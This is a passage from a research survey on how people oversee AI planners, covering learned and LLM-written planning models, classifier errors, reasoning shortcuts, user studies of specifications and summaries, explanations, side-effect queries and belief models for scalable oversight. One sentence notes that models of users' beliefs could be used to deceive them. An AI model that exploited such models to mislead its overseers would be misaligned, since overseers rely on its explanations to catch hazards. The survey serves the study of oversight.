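An overseer also can't judge how good the search is by reading the rules. The best version computes "and" as the smaller of two degrees and "or" as the larger, and adds random noise. With the products described above, the planner solved only 68.6% of the tasks with extra lava, using the same rules and encoder.

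### Action models learned from images

If nobody can write complete rules, a system may be able to learn them. *Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces* (Xi, Gould and Thiébaux, 2026) describes a method for learning the preconditions and effects of actions from sequences of images, without a record of which actions took place. The researchers supply the vocabulary, the objects, the names and parameters of the actions, and a full symbolic description of the first and last state in each sequence.

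One network estimates which facts are true in each image, another estimates which action happened between two images, and a third component estimates the rules. Their mistakes can reinforce each other. For example, a misread fact can lead to the wrong action estimate, which then seems to confirm a wrong rule. To prevent this, an optimization program regularly takes three or four sequences and finds the logically consistent set of states, actions and rules closest to the estimates. The networks then train on these corrections.

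Xi and colleagues tested the method on five small planning domains, one of them drawn in two styles. In all six settings, the learned rules matched the true ones exactly, apart from interchangeable names. The system read the images less reliably, getting between 97.8% and 100% of individual facts right, and an overseer who checked only the rules would miss these errors. The lowest figure comes from a domain with five blocks and 36 possible facts, so the average state contained about 0.8 misread facts. If these errors were independent, 45% of states would be entirely correct, though the true share is probably higher because errors tend to cluster.

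The vocabulary and the known first and last states keep the learned model readable. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Planning under Uncertainty in Unknown Models*, instead train a network to sort observations into a limited number of discrete states. A model checker, a program that analyzes all the states of a finite model, can then compute a policy. In an early test on images of the ten digits, the network had 256 states available, although ten would have been enough. The states have no names, so an overseer would still have to work out what each one means.

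### PDDL files written by language models

Language models can write PDDL files from a plain-language description. A conventional planning program then uses the file to produce a plan, which is correct if the file is correct. Tantakoun and colleagues, in a survey of nearly 80 works, distinguish this approach from asking a language model for the plan itself.

The survey cites work in which language models corrected syntax errors in PDDL well but errors of meaning less reliably. They can also produce a valid file that doesn't match the description. One method reached nearly 100% accuracy with GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it wrote only the problem file. Tantakoun and colleagues consider the domain file, which holds the rules, harder to write.

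*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write both PDDL files and revise them with the help of other programs. One program checks the syntax and another searches for a plan. A separate call to the language model then compares the plan with the original description, without seeing the PDDL files, and checks for steps that make no sense. In one test domain, a robot arm sorts rings on pegs, and language models often leave out the rule that a ring under another ring can't move. Without the separate check of the plan, the success rate there fell from 93% to 40%.

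The test set had 106 problems in four domains. Laule and colleagues ran each final plan in a simulator with the true rules, once per problem and model. The last column below gives failed plans as a share of all plans found.

| Language model | Plan works | Plan fails | No plan | Share of plans that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 95 | 9 | 2 | 9% |
| Gemma 4 31b | 65 | 31 | 10 | 32% |
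| gpt-oss-120b | 56 | 21 | 29 | 27% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0 | 4 | 102 | 100% |

With DeepSeek v4 Flash, PDDLCoder solved 89.6% of the problems, while two earlier methods for writing PDDL solved at most 45.3% with the same model. The failed plans matter most to an overseer, because in each case the PDDL file was valid, the planning program had found a solution, and nothing in the file indicated that the plan would fail.

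These rates measure how often the plans work, which can differ from how often the models are correct. For example, a file for the hospital robot that leaves out the wet floor would still produce a working plan on every dry day. Laule and colleagues don't claim that the files are equivalent to the true rules.

Tantakoun and colleagues describe a stricter test, which checks whether the same sequences of actions are valid plans under a generated domain file and a reference file. This test would catch the missing rule if the sequences included a loaded trip on a wet day, but it needs a correct reference file, and a hospital that had one wouldn't need a language model to write another. A more practical option might be to generate several candidate files, as the survey recommends, and look for a situation in which they give different results. Someone who knows the building could then say which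 file is right.

### When the symbols are wrong

Even perfect rules depend on facts that a sensor or classifier has to supply. Suppose the hospital robot's floor sensor, which has been perfect so far, is replaced by a classifier that uses a camera image to decide whether the floor is dry. The classifier is wrong 5% of the time on both wet and dry days. The overseer has approved the policy "take the corridor if the floor is dry and the store if it is wet", and a proof shows that under this policy a loaded robot never enters a wet corridor.

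The floor is wet on one trip in ten, and on 5% of those trips the classifier labels it dry. The robot therefore takes a load through the wet corridor on 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% of trips, or one in 200. At 20 trips a day, this happens about once every ten days. Each time, the robot follows the approved policy, and its model represents the trip as safe.

The opposite mistake is more common. The classifier reports a wet floor on 4.5% of trips when the floor is dry, and about a third of detours through the store are unnecessary as a result. A nurse who notices this may start to ignore the robot's reports of wet floors.

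The overall error rate is also a poor measure of safety unless it is broken down by condition. A classifier could be right on every dry day and miss half of the wet ones, and its overall error would still be 5%. The robot would then make an unsafe trip one time in 20. In the terms used earlier, the fiber of "dock, carrying, floor dry" contains some wet days, so it is contaminated even though the vocabulary includes the right fact.

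Random misreadings tend to show up when someone compares the reports with the floor. Systematic errors can be harder to find, because a system can learn the wrong meaning for a symbol and still make the right decisions. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* calls this a reasoning shortcut.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. Both require the same action, so the car's network can mistake one for the other and still stop every time.

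The hospital could have the same problem with the rule "take the store if the floor is wet or the corridor is blocked". If the encoder swaps the two facts, the robot still chooses the right route on every trip, but it reports a blocked corridor when the floor is wet. A nurse who looks and sees nobody in the way might reasonably send the robot through, because the false symbol gave the wrong reason for avoiding the corridor.

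*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces such shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. If the only rule is that the digits in two images add up to 3, a network can read every 1 as a 2 and every 2 as a 1 without breaking it. More rules can remove the symmetry, which may partly explain why CGWM learned its concepts so well from complete rules. Andreoni and colleagues warn that weaker knowledge could bring shortcuts back.

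As another remedy, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, train a network to satisfy the rules while also comparing each input with a handful of labeled examples. They report that this effectively avoids shortcuts. The hospital could probably take this precaution with little effort by labeling a few photographs "wet floor" and "blocked corridor."

### Language models that plan directly

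A language model can also write the plan itself. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave language models PDDL files for 360 new tasks in eight domains and checked every plan with a validation program. In a revised version of the comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, while the best classical planner solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, and the much older GPT-3.5 solved none. Any valid plan counted, however long, and the classical planners used far less computing power.

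Corrêa and colleagues then replaced all the names in the files with random strings, which leaves the rules unchanged and makes no difference to a classical planner. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped only to 231 solved tasks, but GPT-5 dropped to 152. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognized familiar puzzles, such as Sokoban, from their structure alone. So these models plan partly with information that isn't in the file, and an overseer who reads the file sees only some of what shapes the plan.

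This may not matter much for approving a single plan. Language models don't guarantee valid plans, but a validation program can check each step against the file and reject any plan that breaks a rule, regardless of how the model found it. However, the check can miss problems if the file is wrong or incomplete. The "drive" action from the first section doesn't mention the floor, so a loaded trip through the wet corridor would pass.

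Validation also doesn't help an overseer predict which of several valid plans the model will choose. If the language model controls the robot without validation, the PDDL file is only a description of the planner, and the overseer has to test whether the robot's behavior matches it, for instance with the queries described earlier. To be 95% confident that the robot breaks the wet-floor rule on fewer than 1% of loaded wet-day trips, the overseer would need to see about 300 such trips in a realistic simulator with no violations.

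## What people understand from an abstract model

A complete and correct set of rules can still leave an overseer with the wrong idea of what a planner will do. Researchers often call symbolic models and logical rules interpretable because a person can look up what each symbol means. Only experiments can show whether people can use these models to predict or approve a planner's behavior, and researchers have run few of them.

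### Judging whether a specification is safe

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to check rules for a simulated team of agents. The rules were written in signal temporal logic (STL), which resembles the linear temporal logic described earlier but adds time windows, as in "at some point in the next 10 minutes, the robot is in the ward." A set of such rules, called a specification, limits which plans the agents may follow, whereas a world model predicts the next state. The person checking a specification has to decide whether every plan it allows is acceptable.

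The agents played capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to get a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never moved. Each participant saw 30 pairs of a starting position and a specification. For each pair, they chose one of three answers: every plan that meets the specification wins, no plan can meet it, or at least one plan that meets it loses. Most of the 62 participants were volunteers from the general public, and 13 were classed as familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Everyone received instructions and practice questions first, and earned more for correct answers.

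On average, participants got 45% of the answers right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to answer "valid", and were usually right about valid specifications and wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may look for one winning plan and stop when they find it.

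For example, suppose the hospital robot's specification requires only that it reach the ward with its load within 10 minutes. A nurse thinks of the trip through the store, sees that it is safe and meets the requirement, and approves the specification. But the trip through the wet corridor also meets the requirement. To reject the specification, the nurse has to think of that trip, which means looking for a way the robot could follow the rules and still cause harm.

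Unfamiliar symbols probably don't explain the low scores. Participants saw the specifications as formulas, indented English text or decision trees, and the format made no detectable difference to accuracy, although people preferred the text. Length and nesting made no detectable difference either, but none of the specifications had more than 49 symbols. Participants familiar with formal methods scored higher, but they were very confident in their answers and showed no detectable difference in confidence between right and wrong ones. Across all participants, confidence in right and wrong answers differed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, so an overseer's confidence is weak evidence of whether a specification is safe.

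The participants were new to the task, and a wrong answer cost them less than a dollar. Nurses who know their building might do better, and Siu and colleagues don't treat 45% as an estimate for real robots. But they found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic was interpretable, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors. They recommend showing people several specifications and asking which one is valid, adding examples of the behavior each allows, and training people to look for violations. These suggestions seem sensible, but the experiment didn't test them.

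### Predicting behavior from examples

An overseer could also study a policy summary, which is a small set of example states with the action the planner takes in each. The overseer then has to work out what the planner would do in all the other states, and people seem to do this in at least two ways. They may use imitation, finding the most similar example and expecting the same action, or they may infer the planner's goal and then think about how to achieve it.

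Suppose a summary shows the hospital robot taking a load through the store on a wet day. A nurse who infers that the robot is protecting its load would expect an empty robot to take the faster corridor, even on a wet day. A nurse who imitates the example would expect the empty robot to go through the store too, and would need to see an example with an empty robot to predict its route correctly.

*Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) uses two algorithms to choose examples of an agent's behavior, one for readers who imitate the agent and one for readers who infer its goals. The first picks the examples that minimize errors when a simulated reader copies actions from similar states. The second picks short sequences of actions that rule out as many wrong goals as possible. On the states that the researchers later used to test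 people, simulated readers predicted 67% to 100% of actions correctly from the summary made for them, but only 11% to 33% from the summary made for the other kind of reader.

The researchers then recruited 147 people online. Some saw examples of a program choosing drugs for simulated HIV patients based on six blood measurements, with the disease and drug names disguised. Others saw an agent moving across a grid of colored tiles. Each participant studied one summary and predicted nine further actions. The table shows the average share of actions they predicted correctly.

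| Task | Summary for imitators | Summary for inferring goals | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 45% | 33% | 25% |
| Colored grid | 38% | 37% | 20% |

In the HIV task, 78% of participants described a form of imitation when asked how they made their predictions, and only one described inferring a goal. This fits the finding that the summary for inferring goals worked worse. In the grid task, where the choice of summary made no significant difference, 27% described inferring a goal, 15% described imitation, and the other answers were too vague to classify. People who described inferring a goal got 66% right, compared with 27% for those who described imitation, but this may partly be because people who understood the task better also explained their reasoning better.

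A summary made for the wrong kind of reader lowered people's scores in one of the two tasks. Lage and colleagues suspect that people fall back on imitation when a subject is unfamiliar, which would mean that new and experienced overseers need different examples. The low scores overall are probably a bigger problem, since people were wrong more than half of the time even with the best combination of task and summary. Some participants also used distinctions that the planner didn't. For example, a few thought the agent on the grid was heading for the center of the screen, although they had been told that it responded only to color.

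### Summaries of several robots

Another kind of summary is an abstract policy graph, in which nodes are abstract states and arrows show how an agent moves between them. An overseer of several robots might get one graph for each. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) compared these separate graphs with a joint summary for teams in which each robot has its own learned policy and sees only its immediate surroundings.

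An algorithm builds the joint summary by combining the robots' records from one run into a single diagram. The diagram shows which robots complete each task, which tasks they do together and which tasks have to come before others. If the records don't determine the order of two tasks, the diagram doesn't specify it.

Twenty participants used both kinds of summary and answered six questions with each, such as which robots were most likely to complete a task or whether one task always came before another. They averaged 4.25 correct answers with the joint summary and 3.1 with the separate graphs, and took about the same time with both. They learned their scores before rating the summaries, but still rated the joint summary significantly higher on only one of seven qualities, completeness. Ratings would therefore have been a poor way to find out which summary people understood better.

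Boggess and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference in scores. Readers of separate graphs have to compare them to work out how the robots cooperate, which is hard. The graphs can also mislead, because each one highlights the most likely sequence of tasks for a single robot, and these sequences may not occur together.

For example, suppose two hospital robots each choose between the corridor, the store and waiting at the dock. In 40% of runs only the first robot takes the corridor, and in another 40% only the second does. In both cases, the other robot is equally likely to take the store or wait. In the remaining 20%, one robot takes the store and the other waits, and each is equally likely to be the one that waits. Each robot therefore takes the corridor in 40% of runs, takes the store in 30% and waits in 30%. Separate graphs for each robot would highlight the corridor for both,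 although they never take it together.

This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it separately. The layouts also differed. Participants saw the joint summary as a table of tasks and a list of ordering rules, which may have been easier to read than a graph. The joint summary showed only the three most frequent plans from 100 simulated runs. In the largest search-and-rescue setting that Boggess and colleagues analyzed, all 100 runs produced different diagrams, so three plans would cover 3% of them. The summary would probably omit a rare but dangerous combination of actions.

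In a second study with 21 participants, the researchers tested written answers to questions about the robots. The researchers' answers included conditions that the records left uncertain and marked them with "may," as in "task B may need to be completed." The comparison answers listed only certain conditions. People predicted the robots' behavior significantly better when the answers included the uncertain conditions, and the extra information didn't slow them down.

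### Restoring a missing fact

An explanation can also start from what a particular user already knows. *Using State Abstractions to Compute Personalized Contrastive Explanations for AI Agent Behavior* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2021) treats the user's understanding as an abstraction of the planner's symbolic model. The user knows the same actions but lacks some of the facts in the actions' preconditions and effects, in the initial state or in the goal. Leaving out facts removes requirements, so every plan that works in the planner's model also works in the user's, but the user can also believe a plan is possible when it isn't.

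The planner isn't told which facts the user lacks, so n candidate facts give up to 2ⁿ possible user models. Sreedharan and colleagues arrange these models in a lattice, with the planner's full model at the bottom. Each step up removes one fact, so the models that lack the most facts are at the top.

A user's question narrows down which model the user might have. In the earlier example, the planner needs a dry floor to drive a load into the corridor. On a wet day, a nurse asks, "Why not the corridor?" The nurse knows about rooms and loads but may not know about the battery or the floor, so there are four possible versions of the nurse's model.

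| Facts known besides room and load | Does the corridor plan work? |
|---|---|
| None | Yes |
| Battery | Yes |
| Floor | No |
| Battery and floor | No |

The nurse thinks the corridor plan works, so the nurse's model must be one of the first two. The algorithm doesn't have to determine which. It takes the most abstract model in which the plan works and searches for a fact that would make the plan fail. The plan still works after restoring the battery, since even the lowest level is enough for a trip. Restoring "floor wet" makes the plan fail at its first step, whether or not the nurse already knew about the battery. The explanation is that the floor is wet today and that the robot needs a dry floor to take a load into the corridor.

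In models like this, restoring one fact is always enough to refute one rejected plan, because a plan fails as soon as a single requirement is unmet. If the user proposes several plans, the algorithm must find the set of facts that refutes them all with the fewest changes to the user's model. This is equivalent to a hard problem called set cover, and no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore also offer a greedy method, which repeatedly restores the fact that requires the fewest changes per plan refuted.

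If one fact can refute at most k of the plans, the cost of the greedy explanation is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k times the minimum. This is the standard bound for the greedy method. The paper gives the factor as ln k, which cannot be right because it is zero when k = 1. In practice the greedy method did much better than the bound. For four rejected plans in a satellite-scheduling domain, its explanations had a cost about 1.4% higher than the best ones and took about 68% less time to find.

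How much detail an explanation can leave out depends on the domain. In the Rover domain, refuting one plan took 3.6 changes to the user's model on average, compared with 169 for explaining every missing fact. In Sokoban, it took 51 changes, compared with 221, probably because Sokoban has few facts and each appears in many places.

The method also covers plans that would work but cost more than the planner's own. Suppose the planner allows loaded trips through the wet corridor but adds a penalty equal to 10 minutes. On a wet day, the corridor route then costs 14 and the store route costs 7. In a model that omits "floor wet", the corridor route costs only 4, because Sreedharan and colleagues give an abstract transition the lowest cost of any concrete transition it covers. Restoring "floor wet" raises that cost to 14, which explains why the robot chose the store route.

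When plans are compared by time, restoring one fact may not be enough. If a wet floor added 2 minutes and a low battery added another 2, the corridor would take 6 minutes with either fact restored and 8 with both. It would be slower than the store only with both. The greedy method's guarantee can't be relied on here, because the method evaluates facts one at a time.

A nurse might also know about the floor but wrongly believe that it is dry. Because of this error, the nurse's model isn't an abstraction of the planner's. To handle such cases, the algorithm starts from a model without any of the facts and explains every use of each fact it restores. This corrects the mistaken belief but may repeat a lot that the nurse already knows.

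Sreedharan and colleagues tested whether less detail makes an explanation easier to use. Twenty-eight students played a version of Sokoban in which they had to turn on a switch before pushing a box. Nobody told them what each action required. When a player tried something impossible, half of the students saw the complete state and rules, while the other half saw only the parts that involved one fact behind the failure. The second group saw more facts after repeated failures.

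The students with the shorter explanations finished in 164 seconds on average, compared with 201 for the others. They also reported a lower workload, at 8.4 out of 20 compared with 10.1. Sreedharan and colleagues call the difference significant but report no statistical test, and with 14 students in each group it could be due to chance. The software picked the missing fact at random from the unmet preconditions, so the study doesn't show how well the search for a minimal explanation works. Finally, the game immediately pointed out every mistake, while an overseer who approves a trip through a wet corridor gets no such warning.

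### Simplifying a model with uncertain outcomes

In *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati extend this approach to planners whose actions have uncertain outcomes. Besides leaving out facts, their system can assume that the planner chooses which of an action's possible outcomes occurs. It can also explain only a step on the way to the goal, or remove actions that don't matter for the question. It looks for the simplest model that still answers the user's question.

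All four simplifications are optimistic, so the simplified model never overstates the cost of reaching the goal or understates the chance of reaching it. Suppose the robot's 7-minute route through the store includes a one-minute attempt to open the ward door, and each attempt works half of the time. The robot needs two attempts on average, so the trip takes 8 minutes on average. The simplified model assumes that the first attempt works and gives 7 minutes. If a nurse asks why the robot can't get through the store in 5 minutes, the simplified model is enough to answer, because the trip takes 7 minutes even when the door opens on the first attempt.

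The guarantee works in only one direction. A simplified model can prove that a trip takes at least 7 minutes or that the chance of success is at most 90%. It cannot prove the upper limit on time or the lower limit on success that an overseer usually needs to know before approving a plan. Proving that a plan is safe requires an abstraction that errs on the side of caution.

The user study divided 180 people into six groups. Everyone read a conversation in which a system explained why a journey by plane would take longer than an hour, then answered a question about how to make the journey faster. One group read an explanation with all four simplifications, one read the full model, and the other four each read a version with one simplification missing. The analysis excluded people who ran out of time or failed a check on whether they had read the instructions.

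With all the simplifications, 22 of the remaining 27 people (81%) answered correctly, compared with 18 of 21 (86%) with the full model. Sreedharan and colleagues count the drop from 22 to 18 as evidence for simplification without accounting for the difference in group size. Excluding people could also have distorted the comparison if the longer text caused more of them to run out of time. Of the 30 people recruited for each group, 73% answered correctly with the simplified model and 60% with the full one, but a difference of four people could easily be due to chance.

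The difference in speed is clearer. People who answered correctly took 238 seconds with the simplified model and 394 with the full one. Most of that gap could be reading time, since the full explanation was about 3,100 characters longer, which might take two minutes to read. But length can't explain all of it, because the group that read about irrelevant actions took longer than a group with a considerably longer text. Satisfaction was highest with the full model, at 90%, so people seem to like detail even when it slows them down.

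### Questions that nobody asks

The algorithm searches for a missing fact only after a user rejects the planner's choice. The nurse asked about the corridor because the robot had taken an unexpected route. If the planner instead minimized only time, it would drive its load through the wet corridor. The nurse, using the 8-state summary that leaves out whether the floor is wet, would have chosen the same route. The nurse would therefore have no reason to reject the plan, and the algorithm would never report the wet floor.

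Even a suspicious nurse might not learn that the corridor is wet. If the nurse asks, "Why not the store?", the correct answer is that the store takes 7 minutes and the corridor takes 4. The nurse's model already includes this, so the explanation doesn't need to restore any facts. It is accurate and fully answers the question, but the load still goes through the wet corridor.

A better question would be whether anything on the route could damage the load. But people are more likely to ask this if they already suspect a hazard, and participants in the capture-the-flag study tended to approve specifications that allowed a loss. The planner's model would also need to include the floor, since the algorithm can only restore facts in that model, and "wet" would have to mean the same thing in the model as it does to the nurse.

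A search for the shortest explanation also stops once it has answered the user's objection, even if other hazards remain. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan and colleagues warn that systems can use the same models of people's beliefs to deceive them. But the nurse could miss the wet floor even if the hospital robot answers truthfully, because the question was about something else. The hospital could avoid this particular problem by including the floor's condition in every summary.

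## Deciding which states overseers need to see

The hospital can include the floor's condition in every summary only if someone there already knows that wet floors matter. Every check of an abstraction depends on knowledge like this. A program that looks for contaminated fibers needs to be told which concrete states are unsafe, because the planner's world model doesn't mark them. The hospital robot's 48-state model, for example, includes the state of a loaded robot in a wet corridor but doesn't label it unsafe. People have to supply that judgment by writing down an unsafe condition, labeling recorded outcomes or answering the planner's questions.

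### Written conditions and labeled outcomes

The hospital's written condition could be "in the corridor, carrying a load, floor wet". *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* describes algorithms that take such a condition as a formula and search for a plan that never makes it true. They also predict which states leave the planner unable to avoid the condition. This helps an overseer because trouble can start before the robot reaches an unsafe state. If the store is closed on a wet day, a loaded robot at the dock is still safe but cannot reach the ward without entering the wet corridor.

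A written condition is precise but covers only the hazards its author thought of. Labels can reveal others. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) describe an agent that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it, because its model doesn't include this effect. One of their remedies is to have the agent learn about such effects from user feedback. In the same way, a nurse who finds a spoiled load can label the trip "bad" without knowing what went wrong, and the hospital can later use these labels to test an abstraction. But the harm has to happen first, at least in a simulator, and it has to be in the sample. A random sample of 20 trips has a 12% chance of including no wet floor.

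### Side effects in symbolic planning

A planner can look for possible hazards itself by checking what its plan changes beyond what the user asked for. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) formally defines these side effects for symbolic models. A fact is a side effect of a plan if it is false at the start and true at the end, or the reverse, and the change is not part of the goal.

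By this definition, "no longer at the dock" is a side effect of every trip to the ward, though nobody minds it. Taking a load through the wet corridor doesn't count as one, because the definition compares only the first and last states, and the robot has left the corridor by the end. Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan (2024) point out in *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* that a modeler can add facts that record what happened along the way. The hospital could add "load exposed", which becomes true when a loaded robot enters the wet corridor and stays true.

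A cautious planner might choose the plan with the fewest side effects. On a wet day the corridor route has two (the robot has left the dock and exposed the load) and the store route has one, so this planner takes the store route. If the model also includes the battery, and only the longer store route lowers it from high to medium, that route has three side effects, because "battery high" becomes false and "battery medium" becomes true. The planner then takes its load through the wet corridor instead. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that counting doesn't separate harmful changes from harmless ones. Weighting the changes would help, but someone would have to supply the weights.

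Klassen and colleagues instead ask whether a plan interferes with other agents. A plan has a goal side effect if another agent could reach some goal before the plan but cannot afterwards. In their example, a robot truck leaks oil on every grid square it touches, and animals cannot cross the oil. If the truck drives straight to its factory, the oil blocks all three of the animals' possible goals. The truck can clean up to three squares, and if it chooses them well, the oil blocks only one goal. A raccoon can still reach its fountain but needs a new route, which Klassen and colleagues call a policy side effect.

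For this method, the planner needs a list of goals that others might have. If it weights each goal by the probability that the next agent will pursue it, the plan with the lowest total is the least likely to block that agent. In the hospital, the planner would avoid exposing a load only if the list included something like "use dry bandages".

### Learned models and incomplete goals

People who write symbolic models by hand usually design the model and the goal together. The model then contains little beyond what the task needs, and the goal covers the parts that matter. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, argue that this connection is lost when the model is learned, because a learned model may describe far more of the world than the person writing the goal has considered.

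That person may not know that the model includes a relevant fact, or may misunderstand it, for example by misjudging how small an object must be to count as "small". They may also overlook a hazard that they would have thought of while building the model by hand. People without training may expect the planner to fill gaps with common sense, as a human assistant would.

The extra detail can also help the planner avoid side effects. If a learned model includes "load exposed", the planner can predict the exposure before the trip, even though the nurse's goal mentions only the ward, and then look for another route or ask. This works only if the model includes the fact and predicts it correctly. Klassen and colleagues therefore define side effects in this paper as changes in the real world, which an inaccurate model may fail to predict. A planner that ignores unlikely outcomes can also cause side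 effects it didn't predict.

Their position paper has no experiments, and *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* used models into which the researchers had written the relevant facts by hand. It is therefore unclear how often learned models will be detailed enough. As described earlier, language models tended to leave out rules when they wrote PDDL files. Klassen and colleagues recommend that learning algorithms cover more effects than a task requires. They also want new benchmarks, because standard planning competitions assume that every goal is complete.

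### Choosing which questions to ask

A planner can ask the user whether a possible side effect is acceptable, but the user would soon tire of questions about every feature. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) presents a way to choose a few useful questions. The robot sorts the features of its world into free features, which it may change; locked features, which it must not change; and unknown features, which it treats as locked until the user says otherwise.

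To narrow down the questions, the robot considers the possible answers and works out the best policy for each combination. Zhang and colleagues call these the dominating policies. An unknown feature is relevant only if at least one dominating policy changes it. Suppose the hospital robot has these options on a wet day:

| Route | Minutes | Unknown feature it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Store | 7 | None |
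| Wet corridor | 4 | Load exposed |
| Store, leaving its door open | 6 | Door left open |
| Store, moving a linen cart | 8 | Cart moved |

The robot has no reason to ask about the cart. Even with permission to move it, the plain store route would be faster.

If the robot may ask about only one feature, it compares the questions by their maximum regret. Let u(Q, C) be the value of the best policy available after the robot asks about the features in Q, if the features in C are the ones that are really free. The maximum regret of Q is

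MR(Q) = max [u(Q′, C) − u(Q, C)],

where the maximum is over all sets C and all other questions Q′ of the same size. It measures how much the robot could lose, in the worst case, by asking Q instead of something better.

If the robot asks about leaving the door open, the worst case is that the answer is no but exposing the load would have been fine. The robot then takes 7 minutes instead of 4, a maximum regret of 3 minutes. If it asks about exposing the load, the worst case is that the answer is no but leaving the door open would have been fine. It then takes 7 minutes instead of 6, a maximum regret of 1 minute. The robot therefore asks, "May I expose the load to a wet floor?"

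If the nurse says no, the robot goes through the store. From the answer, whoever designs the overseer's summary also learns that it has to keep "load exposed" visible. It has to keep the floor's condition visible too, since that determines whether driving into the corridor exposes the load.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 random grids, each with ten carpets that the robot might not be allowed to dirty. Their algorithm found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search and scaled much better as the number of features per question grew. A simpler greedy method did nearly as well when the robot could ask about very few features or almost all of them, but worse in between. Approximations like this can make the questions less useful without making the robot unsafe, because the robot still changes only features it knows it is allowed to change.

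Sometimes a robot starts without a safe plan. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) aims to minimize the average number of questions needed to find one or prove that none exists. Suppose the store is closed and the hospital robot has two detours. Both require opening a fire door, but one also requires moving a bed and the other a cart. Using the probabilities in the paper's example, the robot estimates a 50% chance that it is allowed to open the door, and 60% each for moving the bed and the cart. Starting with the bed or the cart, because permission is more likely, takes 2.24 questions on average. Starting with the fire door takes 1.7, because a "no" rules out both detours.

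The robot chooses its questions to find a better or feasible plan rather than the worst hazards, so it will never ask about a dangerous change that wouldn't help it. This is fine for a robot that treats unknown features as locked, but the nurse's answers don't provide a complete list of hazards for judging another planner.

The method also assumes that the features already exist and the user understands them. In its basic form it marks each feature separately, but the hospital's hazard is a combination of features. The robot must be free to change rooms and carry loads, and it never changes the floor. The robot could ask a useful question only because someone had already added "load exposed" to its model.

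Sikes and colleagues avoid asking the person questions by using a model of what the person expects. They compare the final state the person expects with the one the robot will reach, and count the facts that differ. In their example, someone asks a robot to water plants and expects it to use a watering can, but it uses a hose, splashes the heat lamps and starts a fire. The person's exact plan is usually unknown, so the method computes the largest and smallest possible differences, then searches for easy changes to the environment that reduce them, such as removing the hose. Similarly, a hospital could lock the corridor after mopping. But the method needs an accurate model of the person's beliefs, and it assumes that the person and the robot describe the world with the same facts.

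### When the overseer's concepts differ from the planner's

An overseer may use different concepts from the planner and may also misjudge what it did. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, study when human ratings still reveal what the person values. They assume that the person thinks in terms of features, each present in a run of the AI system to some degree. If λᵢ is the true strength of feature i in a run and rᵢ is how much the person values it, the run's true value is

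G = Σ λᵢ rᵢ.

The person doesn't always see the true strengths. After watching or reading something, they believe that feature i has strength εᵢ, so their rating is Σ εᵢ rᵢ. A belief model consists of the features, their true strengths, their believed strengths and any known restrictions on the values. The ratings should reveal the values themselves.

In Lang and Forré's simplest example, a child called Alice rates four stories. The table gives the strength of each feature as she perceives it.

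| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear plot | Scariness | Moral lessons | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Each row is an equation. Stories 2 and 4 give n + m = 1 and 3n + 2m = 4, where n is the value of a non-linear plot and m is the value of moral lessons, so n = 2 and m = −1. Story 3 then gives a value of 1 for scariness, and story 1 gives −2 for rule-breaking. If Alice cares only about these features, the four ratings are enough to predict how much she would enjoy any other story.

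The same calculation can work when the person makes mistakes. Suppose a nurse values a delivery at 3 and an exposed load at −10. The nurse watches a recording of a loaded trip through the wet corridor, doesn't notice the wet floor, and rates the trip 3, the same as a dry trip. An engineer who assumed the nurse saw the wet floor would conclude that exposing the load does no harm, but one who knows the nurse missed it learns only that a delivery is worth 3. If the nurse notices the wet floor in another recording and rates that trip −7, the engineer can infer that exposure is worth −10.

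Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the ratings determine the value of every possible run. This holds whenever weighted sums of the believed strengths can produce the true strengths of every run. The nurse can therefore miss some wet floors but has to notice at least one. If no recording makes the nurse think the load was exposed, any value for exposure fits the ratings, even a positive one.

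Nobody knows a person's belief model exactly, so Lang and Forré ask when another model can take its place. One model covers another if, for any values the person might have, some assignment of values to the first model's features gives every run the same value and every observation the same rating as the second model does. If a model covers the person's true model and is also complete, any feature values that reproduce the person's ratings in that model will evaluate every run correctly, even if the two models use different concepts.

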